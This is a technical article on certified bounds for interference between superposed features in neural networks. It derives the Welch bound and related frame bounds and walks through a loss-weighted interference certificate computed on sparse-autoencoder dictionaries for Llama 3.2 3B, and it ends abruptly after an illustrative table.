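# Certified bounds on interference between features in neural networks: how to compute them and what they show

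## Features, sparse dictionaries and what a certificate claims

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside such networks, and they want to know which properties of the input those numbers represent. There often seem to be more properties than numbers. When there are, several properties share the same numbers and disturb one another, which researchers call interference. A certificate is a proved inequality about interference whose terms one can compute for a given network. Some certificates give a lower bound on interference. Others give the number of properties that can occur together and still be distinguished.

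### Activations, features and superposition

A layer's activation is the vector of *d* numbers it produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of that input. In a language model, *d* is often several thousand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, whose features include being about tennis, describing an event in England and reporting a decisive victory.

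In the linear feature model each feature has a direction of its own in the *d*-dimensional space, and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature *i*, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature. *M* is the number of features, which nobody knows for a real network. On any one input, most of the strengths are zero. The features with nonzero strength are called active. The support is the set of active features, and *k* is the number of features in it.

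The model is a hypothesis and probably does not fit everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that some language models seem to represent the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace rather than along a single direction.

A *d*-dimensional space has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so among *M* directions, with *M* greater than *d*, some pairs must overlap. The overlap of two unit-length directions is their inner product, which is zero if they are at right angles and one if they coincide. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Arora and colleagues suggested an early version of the idea, that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. The best-known source, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume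 and colleagues, 2022), later showed superposition happening in networks where the features were known.

Elhage and colleagues used tiny networks. Each was trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using the same directions for reading as for writing, plus a bias and a ReLU (an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero). When features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each active on only 5 percent of inputs, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never improves the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of this carries over to large networks,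 and thought the neat geometry was the least likely part to do so.

Part of the motivation was the old puzzle of why many neurons, the single coordinates of an activation, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition could explain this, but so could other things. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The features still do not interfere, because their directions remain at right angles. Neurons in a network with random, untrained weights may also be polysemantic, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Certificates therefore concern overlaps between directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, rather than the responses of neurons.

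### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Put the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$a_1 = (1,\,0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Every pair of features has overlap −1/2. Elhage and colleagues note that this triangle is the best layout in the toy model for three equally important and equally sparse features.

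To read out feature *i*, take the inner product of the activation with $a_i$. The result is

$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first term is the desired strength. The sum after it is the interference, to which each other active feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with $a_i$. The table shows this calculation for a few combinations.

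| Strengths of the three features | Activation | Three readouts | Readouts after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the two absent features both read −0.5. These readings are entirely interference, and the ReLU removes them because they are negative. With two features active at equal strength, only the right pair is positive after the ReLU, but at half the true values. If one of the two is much weaker than the other (third row), its readout is negative and the simple decoder misses it.

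A better decoder could recover the strengths 1 and 0.4 exactly. Any two of the directions span a 120-degree wedge, the three wedges fill the plane, and each point in a wedge is a unique combination of its two directions. The decoder therefore only has to find the right wedge and solve for the two strengths. The failure in the third row comes from the readout, since the activation still contains the information.

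The last two rows have the same activation, because three equal strengths cancel and give the zero vector, which the layer also produces when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these cases, however much computation it uses, because it receives the same two numbers in both. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) gives the same activation as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

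### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Unlike in the triangle, the directions in a trained language model are unknown. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a large collection of activations from one layer. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a bias and sets the negative results to zero (in some versions, it sets all but the largest few to zero). This leaves a list of *N* coefficients, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its own direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that this sum comes close to the original activation while few coefficients are nonzero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size to keep few of them nonzero.

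The decoder's *N* directions are the atoms of a sparse dictionary. Ideally, every feature of the network has an atom pointing in nearly the same direction.

The researcher chooses the dictionary width *N* before training, often as a multiple of *d*, so it is not an estimate of *M*. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million atoms would not establish 30 million features, since many atoms probably overlap. Still, the atoms do not depend only on the chosen width. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two models that turn a text into a single vector, and about 70 percent of the atoms in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger size. This is decent evidence that something stable lies behind many atoms, but it does not show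 how many features there are. A theorem applied to a dictionary is primarily about its atoms.

### Recovering a sparse vector from too few numbers

In superposition, an activation gives *d* linear equations for *N* unknown feature strengths, where *N* is greater than *d*. Such a system never has exactly one solution, so the equations alone cannot determine the strengths.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, explains how to get around this. Its central result is that you can recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries, if most entries are zero and the measuring directions are suitable (roughly, no small group of them comes close to cancelling out). Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. In a neural network, the list holds the features' strengths, and the *d* numbers of the activation are the measurements.

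The triangle shows how sparsity can make up for a missing equation. The strengths (1/3 + *t*, *t*, *t*) produce the activation (1/3, 0) for any number *t*. But strengths are never negative and at most two features are active, so *t* must be 0.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about signs. If strengths can be negative, *t* = −1/3 is also allowed and gives (0, −1/3, −1/3), which has two active features and the same activation. The triangle then guarantees recovery for at most one active feature.

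The number of dimensions needed also depends on the decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) compare two cases in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If the decoder can search for a sparse solution, then by classical theorems *d* need only grow in proportion to *k* times a logarithm. If each feature must be readable by a single fixed inner product, *d* must grow nearly as the square of *k*. In both cases, the number of features that fit is exponential in *d* for fixed *k*.

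In engineering uses of compressed sensing, an engineer designs the measuring directions, often by drawing them at random, and so knows that they are suitable. In a language model, training produces the directions and a sparse autoencoder only estimates them, so one has to check whether they are suitable.

### Two kinds of certificate

One kind of certificate is a lower bound on interference. The simplest such bound depends only on the number of directions *N* and the dimension *d*. For example, among any three unit directions in a plane, some pair has an overlap of at least 1/2 in absolute value. The Welch bound generalizes this to *N* directions in *d* dimensions. Three directions pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners have a largest overlap of exactly 1/2, so no other arrangement of three directions in the plane can have a smaller one.

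The other kind is a recovery guarantee, which certifies that up to a certain number of active features can be read back. That number depends on the particular directions as well as how many there are. For the triangle with nonnegative strengths, it is two.

Low overlap between feature directions does not guarantee that the features can be recovered. The triangle has the least overlap possible for three directions in a plane, but its directions sum to zero, so having all three features equally active looks the same as having none active. Its overlap of −1/2 still causes no error when only one feature is active and a ReLU removes the negative interference. Deriving a lower bound on error from a lower bound on overlap therefore requires specifying the readout and how often features occur together.

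### Validity, tightness and relevance to the network

A theorem holds for anything that satisfies its assumptions, so in practice a certificate's validity depends on whether the computed quantities are the ones in the theorem. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses the same triangle to show how easily they can differ. Multiplying the three readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 lowers the largest interference between features to 1/20, a tenth of the theorem's minimum of 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each readout returns a lone active feature at full strength. These readouts return only a tenth or a twentieth of it, and rescaling them to meet the assumption brings the interference back to 1/2. For recovery guarantees, the assumption most at risk is that the activation is a sum of at most *k* atoms and nothing else, because sparse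 autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained.

A valid bound can be far below the true value. The natural measure of this gap is the slack, which is the measured quantity divided by its certified lower bound. The slack is 1 for the triangle but tends to be larger on real models. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) computes a lower bound on a weighted form of interference for 40 clusters of activations from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. No measurement fell below its bound, but the median slack was around 7 or 8, depending on the settings. On four to six of the clusters the bound was zero, which adds no information because a sum of squares is never negative. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of "no violations" unless it also gives the coverage, which is the share of cases with a bound above zero. Recovery guarantees can also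 be loose. For the triangle, a test that allows negative strengths guarantees recovery of only one active feature, although two can be recovered if strengths are never negative.

A certificate can be valid and tight yet tell us only about the dictionary, not the network. The least total overlap rises with *N*, so a researcher can raise the certified minimum by training a wider dictionary on the same network. Closeness to the minimum also doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions of matching width and dimension come within 0.05 percent of the minimum mean squared interference under the best linear readout. They also trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of a language model with random weights, and those dictionaries came within 0.7 percent of the minimum in all ten layers they compared. Dictionaries from trained models are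 mostly further from the minimum, so in those cases the information about what the model learned is in the distance from the minimum, not in the minimum itself.

Even that distance describes only the directions, and interference between them may not affect the network's behaviour. Later layers may filter it out, as the ReLU does in the triangle when a single feature is active. Testing this requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

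## Deriving the least overlap a set of directions must have

L. R. Welch published the Welch bound in 1974 for use in communications, where many signals must share a channel with little interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who apply it to superposition, call it the Welch–Rankin bound.

### The proof

The directions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ form the columns of a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows. The Gram matrix $G = A^\top A$ is the $N$-by-$N$ table of all overlaps, with $\langle a_i, a_j\rangle$ in row $i$ and column $j$. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives the bound from the trace and rank of $G$.

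Each direction has length one, so the diagonal entries of *G* are all 1 and its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is *N*. Because *A* has only *d* rows, *G* has rank at most *d* and so has at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues. We write these as $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, adding zeros if there are fewer than *d*. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, and for a symmetric matrix their squares add up to the sum of its squared entries.

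So there are *d* numbers whose total is *N*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to *N*/*d*:

$$\sum_{i,j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \lambda_m^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{d} \lambda_m\Big)^2 = \frac{N^2}{d}$$

The left side includes the *N* diagonal entries, each equal to 1, which have nothing to do with interference. Subtracting them leaves at least $N^2/d - N = N(N-d)/d$ for the pairs of different directions. There are $N(N-1)$ such pairs, counting each in both orders, so the mean squared overlap satisfies

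$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}$$

The largest of a set of numbers is at least their mean. The coherence, which is the largest absolute overlap, is therefore at least the square root of the right side:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

For three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 3/2 and 3/2. Their squares add up to 9/2, which equals $N^2/d$. The three diagonal entries contribute 3 to this sum, leaving 3/2 for the six off-diagonal entries, or 1/4 each. Each overlap therefore has size 1/2, the absolute value of cos 120°.

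A second route to the same inequality also gives the exact gap. Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, start from the *d*-by-*d* matrix $AA^\top$ and compare it with a multiple of the identity matrix *I*:

$$\sum_{i,j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2 - \frac{N^2}{d} = \Big\| AA^\top - \frac{N}{d} I \Big\|_F^2$$

The right side is a sum of squared matrix entries, so it is never negative. The identity also makes the mean squared overlap easier to compute. For 65,536 directions in 768 dimensions, we can compute it from $AA^\top$, which has about 590,000 entries, instead of *G*, which has over four billion. Finding the largest overlap still requires checking all the pairs.

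### How the bound depends on N and d

The table gives the lower bound on the largest overlap for several widths and dimensions.

| Number of directions *N* | *d* = 768 | *d* = 2,048 | *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0181 | none | none |
| 4,096 | 0.0325 | 0.0156 | none |
| 16,384 | 0.0352 | 0.0207 | 0.0135 |
| 65,536 | 0.0359 | 0.0217 | 0.0151 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0361 | 0.0221 | 0.0156 |
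| Limit for large *N* | 0.0361 | 0.0221 | 0.0156 |

The column for 768 dimensions applies to Pythia-160m, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. Borobia and colleagues examined published dictionaries for one of its layers, with widths from 4,096 to 65,536 atoms. This sixteenfold increase raises the certified minimum from 0.033 to 0.036, about 10 percent. Any further increase in *N* would add less than 1 percent.

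One can see why by rewriting the bound on the mean squared overlap as

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \frac{d-1}{N-1}\right)$$

When *N* is much larger than *d*, the bracket is nearly 1, so the bound on the largest overlap is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With ten times as many directions as dimensions, the bound is within about 5 percent of that limit.

On average, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least $N/d - 1$, which is 4.3 for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 84.3 for 65,536. A wider dictionary therefore has many more small overlaps, though the typical overlap hardly has to grow. The resulting interference depends on how many features are active together.

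When *N* is at most *d*, the bound rules nothing out. At *N* = *d* the formula gives zero, which any set of perpendicular directions attains, and for smaller *N* the bound on the mean is negative. The directions can still overlap. For example, a hundred directions in 768 dimensions could all lie close to a single line, but they don't have to.

The proof relies on the rank of the set of directions, so if they all lie in a subspace with fewer than *d* dimensions, the subspace's dimension can replace *d*, which makes the bound stronger.

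### Readouts that differ from the feature directions

The calculation so far reads out each feature with its own direction. A linear probe or a later layer could instead use directions chosen to pick up less interference. Let $r_i$ be the vector, of any length, that reads out feature *i*, and let *R* be the matrix of inner products $R_{ij} = \langle r_i, a_j\rangle$. The diagonal entry $R_{ii}$ is the gain of the readout, the value it returns when feature *i* alone is active at strength one. The other entries in row *i* are the interference from each other feature at strength one.

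*R* need not be symmetric, so the eigenvalue argument does not apply directly. Borobia and colleagues instead use singular values, whose squares add up to the sum of the squared entries of *R*. *R* also has rank at most *d*, so at most *d* of its singular values are nonzero. The trace of a matrix is at most the sum of its singular values. If every gain is one, the trace is *N*, and Cauchy–Schwarz again gives at least $N^2/d$ for the sum of squares. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so no choice of linear readouts can reduce the overlap below the minimum that holds for the feature directions themselves.

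The condition on the gains is essential, and the proof shows where the triangle with shrunken readouts from Borobia and colleagues escapes it. Its matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.05 & -0.05 \\ -0.025 & 0.05 & -0.025 \\ -0.025 & -0.025 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is now 0.2 instead of 3, so Cauchy–Schwarz only requires the squared entries to add up to $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. They add up to 0.0225. What the theorem bounds from below is therefore the ratio of interference to gain, which is still 0.5 here, and for readouts with any nonzero gains it takes the form

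$$\max_{i \ne j} \frac{|R_{ij}|}{|R_{ii}|} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

This is more than a technicality. When Borobia and colleagues let an optimizer minimize interference without fixing the gains, it simply shrank the readouts.

Accepting a gain below one can reduce the total error, though. Shi and colleagues compare linear readouts by their total squared error, which counts a weakened signal as well as interference. They assume uncorrelated feature strengths with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$. Reading with the feature directions themselves gives an error of at least $\sigma^2 N(N-d)/d$. The best linear readout can reduce this to $\sigma^2(N-d)$, which is smaller by a factor of *N*/*d*. For the triangle, the best readout uses the same three directions at a gain of 2/3, and the total error falls from $1.5\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2$. With 65,536 directions spread evenly over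 768 dimensions, the best gain is about 0.012, and the error is still 98.8 percent of what one would get by always guessing zero. Lowering the gain reduces the error from interference, but the ratio of interference to signal stays the same.

Borobia and colleagues also give a version of the bound that doesn't require exact gains. Suppose that whenever one feature is active alone at strength one, every readout is within δ of the correct value (1 for that feature, 0 for the others), with δ below 1/2. Then each gain is at least 1 − δ and each interference is at most δ, so δ/(1 − δ) is at least the Welch bound. For 65,536 directions in 768 dimensions, δ is at least about 0.035.

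### Which arrangements reach the minimum

The mean squared overlap equals its bound exactly when all *d* eigenvalues are equal, that is, when $AA^\top = (N/d) I$. Such a set of directions is called a tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in the sense that any unit vector's squared inner products with the directions sum to *N*/*d*.

Tight frames are fairly easy to find and can look very different from one another. One is the regular pentagon, which a toy network with five features in two dimensions learned. Its overlaps are 0.31 for neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the others, and the mean of their squares is 0.375, exactly the bound. Another consists of the two axes of the plane, each listed twice. Its mean squared overlap is 1/3, the minimum for four directions, but the two features on each axis share a direction, so no decoder can tell them apart. Borobia and colleagues use copies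 of a basis in this way to show that attaining the minimum mean does not guarantee a usable arrangement.

The largest overlap equals its bound only if the largest squared overlap also equals the mean squared overlap, which requires all overlaps to have the same absolute value. Strohmer and Heath state in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that equality holds if and only if the directions form an equiangular tight frame. The triangle is such a frame, but the pentagon is not. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, the smallest possible for five directions in a plane, while the Welch bound is 0.61.

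An equiangular tight frame in $\mathbb{R}^d$ can have at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions. Each direction $a_i$ corresponds to a symmetric matrix $a_i a_i^\top$, and the entrywise inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their directions. If the squared overlaps all equal some $c < 1$, the $N \times N$ matrix of these inner products has ones on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are $1 - c$ and $1 + (N-1)c$. Both are positive, so the $N$ matrices $a_i a_i^\top$ are linearly independent. The symmetric $d \times d$ matrices form a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$, so $N$ can be at most $d(d+1)/2$.

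Staying below this limit does not guarantee that a set of directions can attain the bound. In three dimensions the limit is six, and six directions attain their bound of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.447. For five directions the bound is $1/\sqrt6$, or 0.408, but according to Strohmer and Heath the best arrangement has a largest overlap of $1/\sqrt5$, the same as for six. Fickus and Mixon list further conditions, including that, unless *N* = 2*d*, a real equiangular tight frame can exist only if the reciprocal of the Welch bound is an odd integer. For 768 dimensions the reciprocal is about 30.7 with 4,096 directions and 27.9 with 65,536, so no arrangement of either size attains the bound, and the true minimum is somewhat higher.

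The Welch bound has the right dependence on *d*, though it is harder to say how far the true minimum lies above it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) constructs $d^m$ directions, for any fixed power *m* and large enough *d*, whose overlaps are all at most $1/\sqrt{d}$ times a constant that depends on *m*. Random directions do worse, with a largest overlap of order $\sqrt{\log d / d}$. Under a normal approximation, the largest overlap among 65,536 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.22, six times the Welch value. Their mean squared overlap is very close to its minimum, so a dictionary can be nearly optimal on average and still have a coherence far above the bound.

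### Higher-order bounds for very large N

As the number of directions $N$ grows, the Welch bound levels off at $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the true minimum keeps rising, because an unlimited number of directions cannot all stay well apart. Welch's paper contains a family of bounds that apply the same argument to higher powers of the overlaps. At order two, the matrices $a_i a_i^\top$ replace the directions. These matrices lie in a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$, so the fourth powers of the overlaps add up to at least $N^2$ divided by that dimension.

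Real directions satisfy a stronger inequality. Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere*, proves that no set of unit vectors has a smaller average than directions spread uniformly over the sphere, which at order two means

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^4 \;\ge\; \frac{3}{d(d+2)}$$

Tan credits an earlier proof of the improved bound for real vectors to Venkov. This bound can show whether a gap between an arrangement's total overlap and Welch's bound is due to the arrangement or to Welch's bound being loose. Datta and colleagues searched numerically for seven directions in the plane with the smallest sum of sixth powers of inner products. They found a sum of 15.3128, well above Welch's third-order bound of 12.25. Tan's bound is 15.3125, so their arrangement was essentially optimal. Welch's bound is lower because it also has to hold for complex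 vectors.

Subtracting the diagonal, as before, turns the order-two inequality into a bound on the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle|^4 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{3N}{d(d+2)} - 1\right)$$

For 768 dimensions, the second-order bound gives no information up to 197,120 directions. It overtakes the ordinary Welch bound when *N* exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, which is 295,296 here. This is also the largest number of directions an equiangular tight frame can have. With 1,048,576 directions, the second-order bound gives 0.045, compared with 0.036 from the ordinary bound, and it approaches 0.047 as *N* grows. The third-order bound gives no information until there are more than 30 million directions. *Stronger Welch Bounds* correctly warns that higher orders become uninformative at fixed *N* and *d*.

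 *Stronger Welch Bounds and Optimal Approximate k-Designs* (2026) adds that equality at a given order is possible only if *N* is large enough.

For more than $d(d+1)/2$ real directions, there is also a simpler replacement, the orthoplex bound, under which the largest overlap is at least $1/\sqrt{d}$. *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (2017) attributes it to Conway, Hardin and Sloane. In 768 dimensions, it is the strongest of the three bounds for fewer than 800 values of *N*, starting just above that limit, and the order-two bound is stronger after that. Neither improves on the ordinary Welch bound for dictionaries of up to 65,536 atoms.

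### What the inequality covers

The inequality holds for any *N* unit directions, whether learned, random or chosen by hand, and for every linear readout with nonzero gains. It requires no data and no assumption about sparsity.

The Welch bound does not cover nonlinear decoders. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two features in one dimension with directions +1 and −1, where the bound is 1, the worst possible value. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability *p*, always at strength one, and is otherwise absent. The activation is the difference of the two strengths. A ReLU decoder reads the positive part as one feature and the negative part as the other, and it fails only when both are active. It explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95 percent at *p* = 0.05. The best linear readout explains half of the variance, however rare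 the features are.

The Welch bound does not bound the network's loss on its task. A network may never need the exact strength of a feature, and two features that never occur together cause no interference even if their directions overlap, though the bound counts every pair equally. Weighting the pairs by how often and how strongly their features are active together gives a different certificate, which depends on the data.

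Finally, the inequality does not show whether the *N* directions are features of the network. If the network represents only 700 features in 768 dimensions, they need not interfere, however wide the dictionary is. But the bound is insensitive to *N*, so the number of features need not be known precisely. If a layer with 768 dimensions represents at least 4,096 features, each along its own direction, then some pair overlaps by at least 0.0325, and even far more features would raise the ordinary Welch bound only to 0.0361. It is harder to show that the layer represents that many features.

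## Computing a certified interference bound on a language model

The Welch bound counts every pair of directions equally, although some overlaps probably matter much more than others to a model's predictions. Javidnia gives each pair a weight based on the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability it assigns to the token that comes next. The certificate is a lower bound on the weighted interference.

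### A dictionary for each cluster of activations

Javidnia ran Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 256-token sequences from Wikipedia articles, English web text and computer code, and by default kept the layer-16 activation of every eighth token. This produced about 200,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 128 groups of nearby activations. Javidnia included 124 of these groups in the interference analysis and computed the certificate for 40.

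Clustering is used because a single dictionary may not suit every context. Javidnia later argued in *Semantic Sections* (2026) that a feature may need a different direction in each cluster, with maps between neighbouring clusters to match the directions.

Each cluster gets its own dictionary, learned by sparse coding from that cluster's activations. In the main runs, each dictionary has 256 atoms. These could all be at right angles to each other in 3,072 dimensions, so they need not overlap at this stage, although Javidnia calls the dictionaries overcomplete.

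### Weighting pairs of atoms by loss gradients

For 512 tokens in each cluster, Javidnia computes the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the activation. Its inner product with an atom, $u_i = \langle a_i, g\rangle$, is the slope of the loss along that atom, or how fast the loss rises as the activation moves in that direction. Averaging the products of slopes over the *n* sampled tokens gives a 256-by-256 matrix:

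$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u_i^{(t)} u_j^{(t)}$$

The weight of a pair is the absolute value of its entry, after dividing out the typical size of the two slopes:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{|G_{ij}|}{\sqrt{(G_{ii}+\varepsilon)(G_{jj}+\varepsilon)}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Javidnia takes absolute values because entries of *G* can be negative, and an overlap with a negative weight would count as a benefit.

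Suppose the slopes along one atom are 2, −1, 0 and 1 on four tokens, and those along another are 1, −1, 1 and 1. Their products sum to 4 and their squares sum to 6 and 4, so the weight (ignoring ε) is $4/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.82. A weight near 1 means the two slopes rise and fall together or in opposite directions. Unrelated slopes that average zero give a weight near 0.

Dividing the second atom's slopes by 100 would leave the weight at 0.82. Two atoms that hardly affect the loss can therefore have as large a weight as two that affect it strongly, unless their slopes are so small that ε matters. Javidnia calls pairs with large weights consequential, but the weight measures only whether the two effects go together.

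The weights also depend partly on the overlaps. If gradients pointed equally often in every direction, $G_{ij}$ would be proportional to $\langle a_i, a_j\rangle$, and the weight would be the absolute overlap. Real gradients are surely less uniform, but choosing atoms with large weights will still tend to favour atoms that overlap.

The Fisher matrix is a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes. It averages over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Javidnia describes *G* as a Fisher matrix but uses the next token in the text, which makes it an empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix. The two are close only if the model's predictions are close to the true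 distribution of the data. A surprising token produces a large gradient, which the empirical Fisher counts in full, while the Fisher matrix weights that token's contribution by the low probability the model gave it.

The substitution is common, and *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, justifies it on the grounds that the correct label matters most for the loss. The certificate holds for any nonnegative weights, so the substitution affects only what the weights mean. Anyone who wants the true Fisher matrix can sample the next token from the model before computing the gradient.

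The certificate is exact for the weights computed from the sample. To cover the whole cluster, it would also need a margin for sampling error, which Javidnia's procedure doesn't include. With 512 independent tokens, two unrelated slopes would typically get a weight of around 0.04 by chance.

### Effective rank and projection

The next step reduces the number of dimensions. The effective rank of *G* is

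$$R_{\text{eff}}(G) = \frac{(\operatorname{Tr} G)^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(G^2)} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots}$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of *G*. If *q* of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is *q*. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates. The ratio always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Javidnia rounds it up to a whole number *r*.

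The Welch bound limits the same ratio, the effective rank, to at most *d*. For the Gram matrix of *N* unit directions, this ratio equals $N^2$ divided by the sum of all squared overlaps.

Javidnia then finds the *r* directions along which the cluster's activations vary most (their top principal components), projects every atom onto the space they span and rescales each projection to length one. If the columns of the matrix $B_r$ are these directions, the new atoms and their overlaps are

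$$\hat a_i = \frac{B_r^\top a_i}{\|B_r^\top a_i\|}, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle \hat a_i, \hat a_j\rangle$$

After this step the atoms live in *r* dimensions instead of 3,072, and any set of more than *r* of them must overlap.

The projection can create overlap. For example, the atoms (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995) have an overlap of 0.01. If the projection keeps only the first coordinate, both become the number 1 after rescaling, and their overlap is 1. Similarly, 60 atoms at right angles in the full space must interfere once projected into 20 dimensions. The certificate therefore applies to the projected atoms, and a positive bound does not imply that the original atoms overlap.

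The projected overlap matters only if the model ignores the discarded dimensions, and I would not assume that it does here.

The eigenvalues beyond the effective rank can still make up a large share of the total. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the effective rank is just under 4, but the four largest eigenvalues add up to only 10.3 of the total of 20. Also, *r* comes from the gradients, but the *r* directions come from the activations, and the directions in which activations vary most aren't necessarily the ones to which the loss is most sensitive.

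The choice of rank matters a great deal because a smaller *r* gives a larger bound. With 512 sampled gradients, the ordinary rank of *G* could easily be the full 256. Setting *r* to 256 would make the bound zero in every cluster of 256 atoms, because 256 atoms need not overlap in 256 dimensions.

### Proving the bound on a subset of atoms

Choose a threshold τ and a subset *A* of *s* atoms such that every pair in the subset has a weight of at least τ. The weighted interference on the subset is the sum of $W_{ij}K_{ij}^2$ over its pairs, counting each in both orders. It satisfies

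$$\sum_{i \ne j \in A} W_{ij} K_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \tau \sum_{i \ne j \in A} K_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \tau\left(\frac{s^2}{r} - s\right)$$

The first step holds because squared overlaps are never negative, so replacing each weight with one that is no larger cannot increase the sum. The second step applies the Welch argument to *s* unit directions in *r* dimensions. If *s* is at most *r*, the right side is zero or negative, so the bound is set to zero.

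For example, with 60 atoms, 20 dimensions and a threshold of 0.05, $s^2/r - s$ is 180 − 60 = 120, and the bound is 6. The bound is a total over 3,540 ordered pairs, whose mean squared overlap must be at least 0.034. The proof does not convert this total into an amount of loss.

Javidnia first derives a bound over any set of atoms, using the smallest weight in the set as the threshold. For the whole dictionary, this bound is correct but weak, because a dictionary of 256 atoms has 32,640 pairs and a single pair with a weight near zero lowers the whole bound. The subset avoids this by leaving out atoms that belong to such pairs. The table compares some invented cases, all with *r* = 20.

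| Atoms in the subset | Smallest weight | $s^2/r - s$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | 0.0001 | 3,020.8 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 120 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
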